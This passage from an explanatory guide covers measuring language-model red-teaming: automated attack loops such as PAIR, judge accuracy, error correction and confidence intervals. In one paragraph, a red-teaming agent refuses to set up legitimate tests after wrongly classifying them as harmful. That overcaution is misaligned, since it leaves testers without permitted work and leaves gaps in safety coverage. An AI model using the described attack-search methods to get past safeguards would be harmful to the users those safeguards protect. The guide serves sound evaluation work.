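Sending a hundred wordings once each gives the best estimate of the average. Sending twenty wordings five times each gives a less precise estimate, but it helps the tester see which wordings are weak.

The value of each new wording falls as the list grows. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) compared Llama 2 70B Chat's best and worst scores on differently worded versions of the same ordinary tasks. The average gap was 16 points with two wordings, 34 with five and 45 with eleven. Testers also have to check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human reviewers rejected 10% of the automatically generated paraphrases for one set of tasks and 16% for another.

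Harmless requests need the same treatment if the tester also cares about unnecessary refusals. Zhou and colleagues found that 6% to 18% of 250 harmless prompts were answered in the standard wording but refused in another.

### How an automated attacker searches

The methods so far fix the inputs in advance. An automated attacker chooses each new input in the light of earlier results, in a loop that PyRIT's orchestrators can run:

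1. Generate an input, often with another language model.
2. Send it to the target system.
3. Have a judge score the reply.
4. Revise the input, using the score or the reply, and go back to step 2.

The loop ends when the attack succeeds or when the query budget, the maximum number of inputs, runs out.

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is a well-known attack of this kind. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* reports PAIR's results on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with three sets of instructions for the attacking model. The best set succeeded on 24% of the goals with one round, 47% with two and 69% with three.

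Some of that rise would have happened without learning from the replies. Three independent tries with a 24% chance each would succeed at least once 56% of the time, or less often if some goals are harder than others. The measured 69% is higher, which suggests that revision helped. On another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose from 35% to 75%, but independent tries could have reached 73%. With only 100 goals, a gap of two points could easily be chance.

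Researchers have also tried to search with fewer queries. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023) starts with a large pool of possible inputs and a limit on how many the tester may send. The method sends a small random batch, scores the replies, and fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the scores of untried inputs and how uncertain each prediction is. The next batch consists of inputs that seem likely to beat the best score so far, because their predicted scores are either high or very uncertain. The method repeats the scoring, fitting and selection until it reaches the limit.

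A search like this can waste queries on near-copies of one successful input. The 2023 method therefore measures how much wording its test cases share and gives variety more weight when the overlap is too high. Later searches also look for failures that are diverse as well as severe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 example by Samvelyan and colleagues. One way to find diverse failures is to keep the best prompt found so far in each cell of a grid. A new prompt can replace only the prompt in its own cell, so variations on a single success can't fill the whole collection.

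Work from 2025 automates more of the planning. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that writes its own test cases from short descriptions of 314 kinds of risk. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the system reached a success rate of 0.90, compared with 0.21 for a set of test cases compiled by people. Because this compares a search with a fixed list, it shows the strength of the attack and doesn't establish that the model is more dangerous in ordinary use. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an automated attacker on several measures, including how many distinct failures it finds per unit of time, how many threat categories they fall into and how many recur in independent trials.

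By 2026, an AI agent could run a whole red-teaming exercise from a plain-language description. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes one built by the security firm Dreadnode. A single operator used it to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. A full assessment would take days. The same model, Kimi 2.5, was both attacker and judge, so its judging errors could have affected the choice of attacks as well as the score. The agent also sometimes refused to set up legitimate tests because its underlying model classified the requests as harmful, which can leave gaps in the most sensitive categories.

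Teams choosing an attacking model may have to trade reliability against variety. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs in which language models tried to break into the same computer system. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini took 98 different routes in 100 runs. The target was conventional software, so the percentages don't carry over to attacks on chatbots. Still, a team may need a different attacker for finding new weaknesses than for confirming a known one.

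### Why a search does not give a failure rate

Suppose a search sends 200 messages to a shop's chatbot and 60 of them succeed. The hit rate is 30%, but we can infer almost nothing from it about how often customers will meet the failure. The search was designed to move towards messages that work, and its hit rate would have been different if it had run for longer. Eshra and colleagues likewise say that an adaptive search shows where and how a model fails, but not how probable the failure is among independently specified inputs.

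A search can still help with the estimate by revealing a stratum that nobody had thought of. If most of the 60 successes concern disputed invoices, the tester can collect a fresh sample of ordinary messages about disputed invoices that the search did not write. If the system fails on 10% of the sample and such messages make up 0.1% of use, this stratum adds one failure per 10,000 messages to the total.

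The same care applies to claims about how strong an attack is. Developers of an attack usually try many versions and keep the best, so some of the best version's measured success will be luck. If 50 versions each have a true success rate of 10% and the developers test each version once on 20 goals, there is an 89% chance that at least one version will succeed on five or more goals and appear to have a rate of at least 25%.

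Testers can avoid this error by dividing the goals before they begin. They tune the attack on one part, freeze it, and then score it on the rest. These held-out goals should not be rewordings of the ones used for tuning, and testers who want to claim that the attack works on new kinds of harm should hold out whole categories. The held-out score measures what a well-prepared attacker could achieve, but not how often users will meet the failure. An untuned attack can greatly understate what such an attacker could achieve. In a US government test covered in a later section, tuning raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

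### When to stop looking

A tester can always try one more prompt, so the plan needs a stopping rule. A reasonable minimum is a set number of attempts for every cell of the grid. After that, whether to continue depends on how likely further testing is to find anything new.

Good-Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, offers an answer. The tester sorts the successful attacks into types and counts how many types have appeared exactly once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the share of items in a sample that are the only one of their type. If 12 of 200 successful attacks are the only one of their type, the estimate is

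12 / 200 = 6%

so about 6% of further successes would be of a type that the tester has not yet seen.

*Forking* (2026) sets out the mathematics. Let *q* be the probability that a successful attack belongs to a particular type. The chance of seeing that type exactly once in *n* + 1 successes is (*n* + 1)*q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Dividing by *n* + 1 gives *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the chance that the type is absent from the first *n* successes and appears in the next. Summing over all types gives the chance that the next success is of a new type. In a large sample, the number of types seen once divided by the number of successes is therefore a good guide to that chance.

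The tester can use the estimate to calculate how many attempts it will take, on average, to find a new type. If 2% of attempts succeed and 6% of successes are of a new type, the average is about 830 attempts (1 ÷ (0.02 × 0.06)). The tester can then decide whether another type is worth that many attempts. The average will rise as the search continues, because each discovery leaves fewer types to find.

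The calculation assumes that the successes are independent and that the sampling method stays the same. An adaptive search violates both assumptions. Once it has found a weakness, it may produce a hundred successes of the same type, which pushes the estimate towards zero while other weaknesses remain undiscovered. Testers should therefore apply the formula to a batch of independently drawn attempts. An estimate from attacks in English also does not cover attacks in Welsh.

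The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the types. Sorting 200 successes into five broad groups may leave no group with exactly one member, and the estimate would then be zero. The tester should write down the sorting rules before counting. Even a sound estimate of 6% describes only how common the unseen types are, and one of them could be the most harmful.

### What people find and what automation finds

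The largest direct comparison of human and automated attackers comes from Crucible, Dreadnode's website of puzzles that involve attacking language models. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 puzzles. Users who automated at least some of their work on a puzzle solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Automation did best on puzzles that required systematic exploration. On some puzzles that required creative reasoning, people who solved them by hand were about five times faster than those who solved them with automation.

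The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write a script may already have been more skilled. The researchers also classified sessions partly by the number of requests, labelling those with more than 1,000 as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. People who gave up quickly were therefore more likely to count as manual. Persistence mattered a great deal because only 2% of individual attempts succeeded.

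*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives further reasons for caution when comparing human and automated attacks. Entrants in open competitions, such as the public contest for attacking agents covered in a later section, range from experts to beginners, so the average result understates what a skilled person can do. An automated attempt also costs far less than a human one, so comparing them per attempt is misleading. Comparing them at equal cost or equal time would be fairer.

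In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed six early exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. They may have left harder areas completely untested. Subject experts with more time explored different risks in more detail. An automated system can work through every cell of a grid without favouring the easy ones, once somebody has defined the cells.

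People have the clearest advantage over automated attackers in defining which harms to look for. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that benchmarks measure harms somebody has already described, whereas their team also looks for new ones. In one operation, they connected a language model to speech software to test whether it could run a voice scam from start to finish. A search that only rewrote text prompts would not have tested that. Automated attackers are also limited by the classifiers that judge the replies. Feffer and colleagues note that the classifiers in some automated exercises were built from datasets that covered only certain kinds of offensive reply, so a search guided by them could overlook the rest.

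There is less evidence on current agents. One of the developers of Dreadnode's agent told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, at deception that depends on social context and at attacks with few past examples to learn from. His opinion deserves some weight because it goes against his interest in promoting the agent, but nobody had yet formally compared the agent with expert testers.

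For now, it makes sense for people to choose the factors, invent new strategies and read the successful attacks, and for automation to try each strategy across many wordings, languages and goals. When a run produces hundreds of apparent successes, people will have a lot to check, because the judge will have labelled some failed attacks as successes.

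## Judging whether a reply counts as a failure

In the postage test, a program could compare the result with the correct price of £18. Free text has no single correct answer to compare with. If a tester asks a chatbot to write a threatening letter to a neighbour, the chatbot may decline in countless ways, write the letter, write a polite complaint instead, or decline and then include the letter as an example of what not to send. Nobody can list in advance every reply that should count as a failure. Software engineers call the means of deciding whether an output is right a "test oracle", and red teamers have to build a substitute.

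### People applying written criteria

The most direct substitute is a person applying a set of rules. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules used at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests the safeguards of leading models. A reply counted as a success for the attacker only if it gave specific, usable guidance and still addressed the original request. For technical requests, it also had to be detailed enough for a specialist to check. A reply that gave the harmful content counted even if it began with an apology, and beginning with "Sure" was not enough without that content.

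*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, used looser criteria. Its labellers rated replies from 1 to 5 and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful, with level 3 including incomplete instructions with many caveats. FAR.AI's labellers would have rejected many such replies as too generic, so the two teams could report different rates for the same replies. Neither team required the information to be correct. That makes sense for testing whether a system will comply, but a specialist needs to check the content to determine how much it would really help an attacker.

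Written criteria are useful only if different people apply them in the same way. The raw share of replies on which two labellers agree can mislead, because they will often agree by chance when most attacks fail. If each marks 10% of replies as harmful at random, they will agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two labellers actually agreed on 91% of replies, kappa would be only 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. FAR.AI's labellers reached 0.80.

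### Keyword rules, classifiers and language models

People are too slow to read every reply in a large test. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies often used a keyword rule that counted an attack as successful if the reply didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase. Such a rule takes little compute and always classifies the same text the same way, but it counts a vague or irrelevant answer as a success. Keyword rules work better when the attack's goal is to produce an exact piece of text. For example, a bank could create a fictitious customer with a unique address and search every reply for that address, although the search would miss a reply that spelled it out letter by letter.

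A classifier can be trained on labelled examples to judge replies. Some researchers used classifiers built to detect toxic language, but these can flag abusive replies that don't answer the request and miss dangerous instructions that are politely worded. The classifier supplied with HarmBench avoids this problem because it takes a description of the harmful behaviour as input along with the reply, and predicts whether the reply is an example of that behaviour.

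The third kind of automated judge is a general language model with written instructions. In the simplest version, the model gives a single verdict. StrongReject, a more structured judge, first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the rest of the reply is. JADES splits the harmful request into smaller questions, scores the answer to each and combines the scores.

Mu compared six judges on two sets of hand-labelled replies, using the same underlying model for the five judges that needed one. JADES matched the human labels most often, on 92.3% of replies in one set and 95.2% in the other. The developers of JADES created the first set, which may have favoured it, but it also ranked first on the second set. All the replies were in English and came from older models, so the exact percentages may not hold for a current system.

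A judge with high accuracy can also make serious errors. On the second set, a single-verdict judge from JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate. Only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that rejected every reply would have been 78% accurate. The published figures imply that the JailbreakBench judge caught 55 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged 30 of the 257 failed attacks, so more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

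### Metamorphic relations

Testers can sometimes find an error without knowing the right answer. Someone checking a program that calculates sines may not know the sine of 1, but they know that sin(*x*) must equal sin(π − *x*). If the program gives different values for the two, it has a bug. A rule like this, which links the outputs for two related inputs, is called a metamorphic relation.

A metamorphic relation describes how a system's outputs for two related inputs should compare. In red teaming, the two inputs are usually ones that the target system should treat alike. For example, a chatbot that refuses a harmful request in English should also refuse it in Welsh. The tester has to compare success rates over many attempts, not single replies. A chatbot that always answers the request in both languages would pass the test, so metamorphic relations can only supplement a judge.

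The same idea can expose a bad judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that rewrites replies in ways that should leave the verdict unchanged, such as paraphrasing them or adding blank lines. It also rewrites some replies so that the verdict should flip. None of the four language models tested as judges was reliable on every task. On replies to HarmBench requests, the judges did worst on average when only the layout had changed. The team used only ten original replies from that benchmark, so the scores are rough, but a tester could run the same check on any judge in an afternoon. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proposes a complementary check that alters the judge's written criteria instead of the replies.

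### The same replies scored by different judges

Garak is a widely used open-source program that sends a model ready-made attacks and reports a success rate for each category. Most of its built-in judges (82%) follow fixed rules. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much Garak's results depend on those judges. They ran 25 attack categories three times against three models, at temperature zero, and collected about 23,000 replies. They scored each reply with Garak's own judge and with Grok-4.1, a language model given a general set of instructions. Because both judges scored the same replies, any difference in the success rate came from the judging.

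The two judges disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of replies in six of those. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

The team estimated which judge was right in those 22 categories by asking another language model, GPT-5.2, to work through a series of checks and give its own verdict. Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2 on 72% of replies, and Grok-4.1 matched it on 89%. Garak's judges matched it more often than Grok-4.1 in four categories, including one that tests whether a model reproduces known text (88% against 79%). The highest agreement, 89.9%, came from replacing only 17 of Garak's judges. A majority vote among three language models scored slightly lower than Grok-4.1 alone.

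The 72% and 89% figures measure agreement with a language model, which may share some of Grok-4.1's mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. This is reassuring, but the sample was small and the researcher was not independent. Erez and colleagues also report that a category's success rate could vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. This is an upper limit because they based it on the share of replies on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the total. The finding about the 22 categories is more secure because it doesn't depend on which judge was right.

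### How judge errors change the measured rate

A judge's errors can be described with two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags as successful. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that the judge wrongly flags. If *α* is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rate will on average be

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

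Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true failure rate of 0.5 and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first system, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the second. The judge flags replies from the second system more readily, so that system looks less safe although the two are equally vulnerable. They also cite a study in which a similar problem occurred in practice. Two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's typical safe replies for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

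The formula also shows that false positives push the measured success rate above the true rate when few attacks succeed, because there are many failed attacks to misclassify. Missed successes push it below the true rate when most attacks succeed. For a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.04, these errors cancel out when the true success rate is about 29%.

### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for *α* gives a corrected rate:

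*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Suppose a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.04 flags 6% of 1,000 replies (all these numbers are invented). The corrected rate is

(0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04) = 2.3%

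Of the 60 flagged replies, about 21 are real successes and 39 are false alarms.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, so the corrected rate inherits the uncertainty of those estimates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined variance. Let *M* be the measured rate, *n* the number of replies the judge scored, and *h*<sub>0</sub> and *h*<sub>1</sub> the numbers of hand-labelled failed and successful attacks. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

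[*M*(1 − *M*)/*n* + (1 − *α*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*h*<sub>0</sub> + *α*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*h*<sub>1</sub>] / (TPR − FPR)²

The square root is the standard error. The table applies the formula to the example, with 100 hand-labelled successes.

| Hand-labelled failed attacks | Standard error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.4 percentage points |
| 300 | 1.6 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1.1 percentage points |
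| Unlimited | 0.9 percentage points |

With 100 labelled failures, the standard error is as large as the corrected rate, so the tester can't distinguish 2.3% from zero. Halving the error takes about 1,000 labelled failures. Labelling more successes would barely reduce it, because *α*² is tiny when attacks rarely work. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labelling.

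A tester who can have people label 1,000 randomly chosen replies may not need the correction, because those labels would be enough to estimate a true rate of 2.3% directly, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. In this example, the correction is worthwhile mainly when the labels already exist from an earlier test of the same system with the same attack and judge.

Testers can also use simulation to include uncertainty about the judge's error rates in the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, estimated its judge's error rates from 164 hand-labelled pairs of comments. The researchers resampled both the papers and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected rate each time. The spread of the results shows the combined uncertainty from the sample of papers and the estimated error rates.

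The correction can fail badly. If the same judge had flagged only 3% of replies, the formula would give −1.2%, which usually means that the true rate is too low for this judge to measure. The formula is also unstable when the TPR and FPR are close together, because it divides by their difference. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) asked a language model to mark biology answers from two other models. The judge's TPR and FPR differed by 0.38 for one model's answers and by 0.09 for the other's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the measured rate or the FPR by about 11. Fiedler also found that using one set of error rates for both models could reverse the comparison, making the worse model appear better with high confidence.

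### Why repetition multiplies false positives

A judge's errors matter more when a single flagged reply is enough to count a goal as achieved. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *N* attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>*N*</sup>. That is 10% after ten attempts and 63% after 100, so a tester would measure an ASR@100 of 63% even for a perfectly safe system. Keeping that figure below 5% would require a judge that wrongly flags no more than about one safe reply in 2,000.

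The errors may not be independent. If a judge flags 10% of the safe replies to one request in ten and never errs on the others, its average FPR is still 1%, but even a very long test would wrongly flag only 10% of the requests. Testers can check for this by seeing whether the false alarms cluster on a few requests.

This effect may help explain why the three judges in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment disagreed so widely after 100 replies per request, and why all three gave a higher rate than an informal human reading. Small differences in how judges treat a single reply can become large over 100 replies.

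*A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem in attacks that rely on many attempts. The researchers collected human labels for 6,642 replies that an automated judge had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request had the highest measured success rate. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal before counting it as achieved.

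The study's title refers to a further test, in which four other judges did little better than chance on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies. This result applies to hard cases, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the test as harmful, rightly or wrongly. The test therefore lacked the obvious refusals that any judge would classify correctly. This selection probably helps explain why HarmBench's classifier scored as low as 45% on some of these replies but 88% in one of Mu's tests, which included refusals. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged replies were real successes. Its counts imply 22% but its percentages give 78%, so its corrected rates need checking before anyone relies on them.

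Adding more judges may not solve the problem. For some requests in the study, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Testers therefore need human labels even when their automated judges agree.

### A procedure for checking the judge

1. Write the success criteria before the test. Have every labeller apply them to the same ten or so replies, discuss the disagreements and revise the wording.
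2. For each target system and attack type, draw a random sample of replies. Two people should label each reply independently, seeing the request and the reply but not the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
3. Calculate kappa. If it is low, clarify the criteria and label a fresh sample. Otherwise, ask a third person to settle the remaining disagreements.
4. Calculate the judge's TPR and FPR separately for each target system and attack type, and publish them with the number of labels behind each.
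5. If the judge has flagged few enough replies for people to read, have them check every one. They should also read a random sample of the rest to look for missed successes.

FAR.AI followed much of this procedure. Its automated judge, which combined three scores from GPT-5.4-mini, counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successful and missed 23.6% of successful ones. The share it missed ranged from 11% for cyberattacks to 33% for biology, so applying the same correction to every topic would have distorted comparisons between topics.

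Two of FAR.AI's choices may have made the judge look better than it was. For the two models that failed most often, the team labelled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. If the judge flags fewer than half of all replies, this sample contains too few unflagged replies, and so too few of the successes the judge missed. Testers who want extra flagged replies should weight the results, as they would with strata. The team also relabelled only the 84 replies on which the judge and the first labeller disagreed. Relabelling them could only bring the labels closer to the judge's verdicts, and it reduced the share of missed successes from 28.5% to 23.6%.

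Checking every claimed success takes far less work than estimating a correction. In the invented example, people would need to read the 60 flagged replies to find the roughly 21 real successes, plus a sample of the other 940. Timm and colleagues' results for GPT-5.5 show how much checking can matter when successes are rare. In a random sample of 100 replies to attacks on that model, the judge flagged two as successes and the first human labellers marked five others. Reviewers then rechecked all seven without seeing the earlier verdicts and rejected every one.

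## How many runs are needed and how uncertain the result is

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate varies by chance from sample to sample. After FAR.AI's reviewers rejected all seven disputed replies, their sample of 100 replies from GPT-5.5 contained no successful attacks, but another 100 might have contained one or two. Testers therefore need to report how far the true rate could be from the measured one, and to decide in advance how many prompts to send and how many times to repeat each.

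### One prompt sent many times

Sending one prompt *n* times under one configuration is like tossing a biased coin. Each run succeeds with probability *p*, and the share of runs that succeed, *p̂*, is an estimate of *p*. A single run scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance, the average squared distance from *p*, is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

Averaging *n* independent runs divides the variance by *n*, so the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The tester uses the observed success rate *p̂* in place of the unknown *p*. If 30 of 100 runs succeed, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many runs.

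A confidence interval is a range computed so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of many repeated studies. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives 21% to 39%. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows the bell-shaped normal distribution.

The normal approximation fails when the success rate is near zero, as it is in most red-team results. If none of 100 runs succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the attack can never succeed. If two succeed, the lower limit is negative.

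The Wilson interval avoids both problems by calculating the standard error from each candidate value of *p* instead of from *p̂*. It contains every *p* for which

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for *p* gives the two limits:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

| Successes in 100 runs | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
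|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| 2 | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 10 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| 30 | 21.0% to 39.0% | 21.9% to 39.6% |

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) checked several kinds of interval on simulated tests with known success rates. With 100 results per test, 95% normal intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals performed well. The 92.5% is an average over true rates spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and normal intervals do much worse near 0%. If the true rate is 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs produce no successes, in which case the normal interval misses the true rate. So at that rate, the normal interval contains the true value only about 63% of the time. The Wilson interval contains it about 92% of the time, still slightly short of 95%.

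### What a clean result allows

When no run succeeds, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest *p* that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is approximately 3/*n*. This result is called the rule of three. If *n* independent runs produce no success, the upper limit on the success rate at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*. The limit is about 1% for 300 such runs and about 3% for FAR.AI's 100 replies without a success, provided those replies were independent. The 3% limit is a little lower than Wilson's 3.7% because the rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.

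The approximation is poor for very small *n*, but the exact equation still works. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a conventional safety test that took three samples of each prompt at temperature zero. Every model scored well, and for several models a large majority of prompts produced no failures. But a prompt that produces no failures in three runs could still have a failure probability as high as 63%.

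The runs must also be independent. If a provider stores its replies and returns the same one to repeated requests, 300 runs may be no more informative than one. A judge that misses successful attacks weakens the result further. If it detects only three in four, 300 runs with no detected successes are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.3%, rather than 1%.

### Many prompts with different success probabilities

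A system's overall success rate covers many prompts, some of which work far more often than others. The earlier formula for dividing attempts between wordings and repeats also applies to whole prompts. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the probability that prompt *i* succeeds, and let *μ* be the average of *p<sub>i</sub>* over the goal distribution. *B* is now the between-prompt variance of *p<sub>i</sub>*, and *W* is the within-prompt variance, the average of *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*).

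One prompt's average over *r* runs can differ from *μ* because the prompt is unusually easy or hard, which contributes *B*, and because its runs vary by chance, which contributes *W*/*r*. Averaging over *m* independent prompts divides both parts by *m*:

variance of the overall rate = (*B* + *W*/*r*) / *m*

The average of *p<sub>i</sub>*² is *B* + *μ*², so the two variances are related by *W* = *μ* − (*B* + *μ*²) = *μ*(1 − *μ*) − *B*.

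In an invented example, the mean success rate is 0.2 and the between-prompt variance is 0.09. The total variance of a single success-or-failure outcome is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the within-prompt variance is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 percentage points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 percentage points |

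Using 900 extra runs on new prompts cuts the error by more than two-thirds, while using them to repeat the same 100 prompts reduces it by less than one percentage point. Even unlimited repetition of those 100 prompts would leave an error of √(0.09/100), or 3.0 percentage points. Repeated runs are therefore useful for learning about a single prompt, but learning about the system takes more prompts.

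When a tester draws prompts independently and sends each one once, every attempt has the same probability of success, *μ*, so the Wilson interval and the rule of three apply to the system's average rate. If 300 different prompts produce no successes, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1% for that average, whereas 300 runs of a single prompt without a success limit only that prompt's rate.

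Repeating runs can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + *W*/*B*, however many repeats are made. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit by having 16 models attempt 99 programming problems five times each under two prompts. For the typical model the factor was 1.34, so no amount of repetition could have narrowed its confidence interval by more than 14%. The models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repeats to average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar result on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and making every call three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from spending the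 same budget mainly on new questions.

Neither study measured attacks, and the programming study used a low temperature of 0.3, which reduces the variation within a problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that, across five random seeds at temperature 1.0, between 12% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, received both a refusal and a compliant reply. At temperature zero, the range was 5% to 12%, and some of those changes were the judge's errors. Most prompts therefore got the same verdict every time, as most programming problems did. But five runs can easily miss rare successes, because an attack that works 5% of the time has a 77% chance of failing in all five.

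Lowering the temperature to make the results steadier does not solve the problem. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of true-or-false questions where the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-question variance is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance becomes 0 or 1 and the between-question variance triples to 1/4. The within-question variance has turned into between-question variance, which repeating the questions cannot reduce.

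### Why pooling all the runs is wrong

In the invented example, with 100 prompts run ten times each, the correct standard error is 3.1 points. Treating the 1,000 runs as independent gives 1.3 points, which is too low because ten runs of one prompt are not ten independent pieces of evidence about the system.

The correct standard error also depends on what is being estimated. A developer checking a repair may care only about those 100 prompts. The prompts are then fixed rather than sampled, so *B* drops out of the formula and the standard error is √(0.07/1,000), or 0.8 points. Pooling therefore gives a standard error that is too small for the wider system and too large for the fixed list. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found that the pooled intervals in their data were typically about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems tested.

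NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the summary of AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark but not on the wider set of similar questions. A red team that reports an interval should state whether the interval describes the fixed benchmark or the wider set.

### Running 384 attacks fifty times each

Repeated runs are most useful when the tester wants to know how reliable individual attacks are. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (July 2025), Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues sent each of 384 different attacks 50 times, for a total of 19,200 runs. They calculated a success rate for each attack and studied the distribution of those rates. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, served as the target and judged the replies, always at temperature 1.

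The distribution had a peak near zero, from attacks that the target nearly always resisted, and a second group of attacks with much higher success rates. Running each attack once would have given the same average, apart from chance, but could not have separated the two groups. The distribution also affects estimates of an attacker's success over many attempts, which the next section covers.

The number 384 comes from the standard error formula. If the margin of error is to be 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and *p* is 0.5, where the variance is greatest, then

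*n* = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 384

This guarantees the margin for the average over all attacks from this generator, even if each attack is run only once. The 50 repeats were a compromise with computing costs. Freenor and colleagues report that further repeats barely changed the individual rates, but 50 runs leave considerable uncertainty about any one attack. A measured rate of 50% has a standard error of 7 points, and an attack with no successes in 50 runs could still work about 6% of the time. The data can distinguish strong attacks from weak ones, but can't reliably rank attacks with similar rates.

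Using one model in all three roles also limits how far the results generalize to other systems. The judge's false positives could account for some of the low but non-zero rates.

### Prompts that share a source

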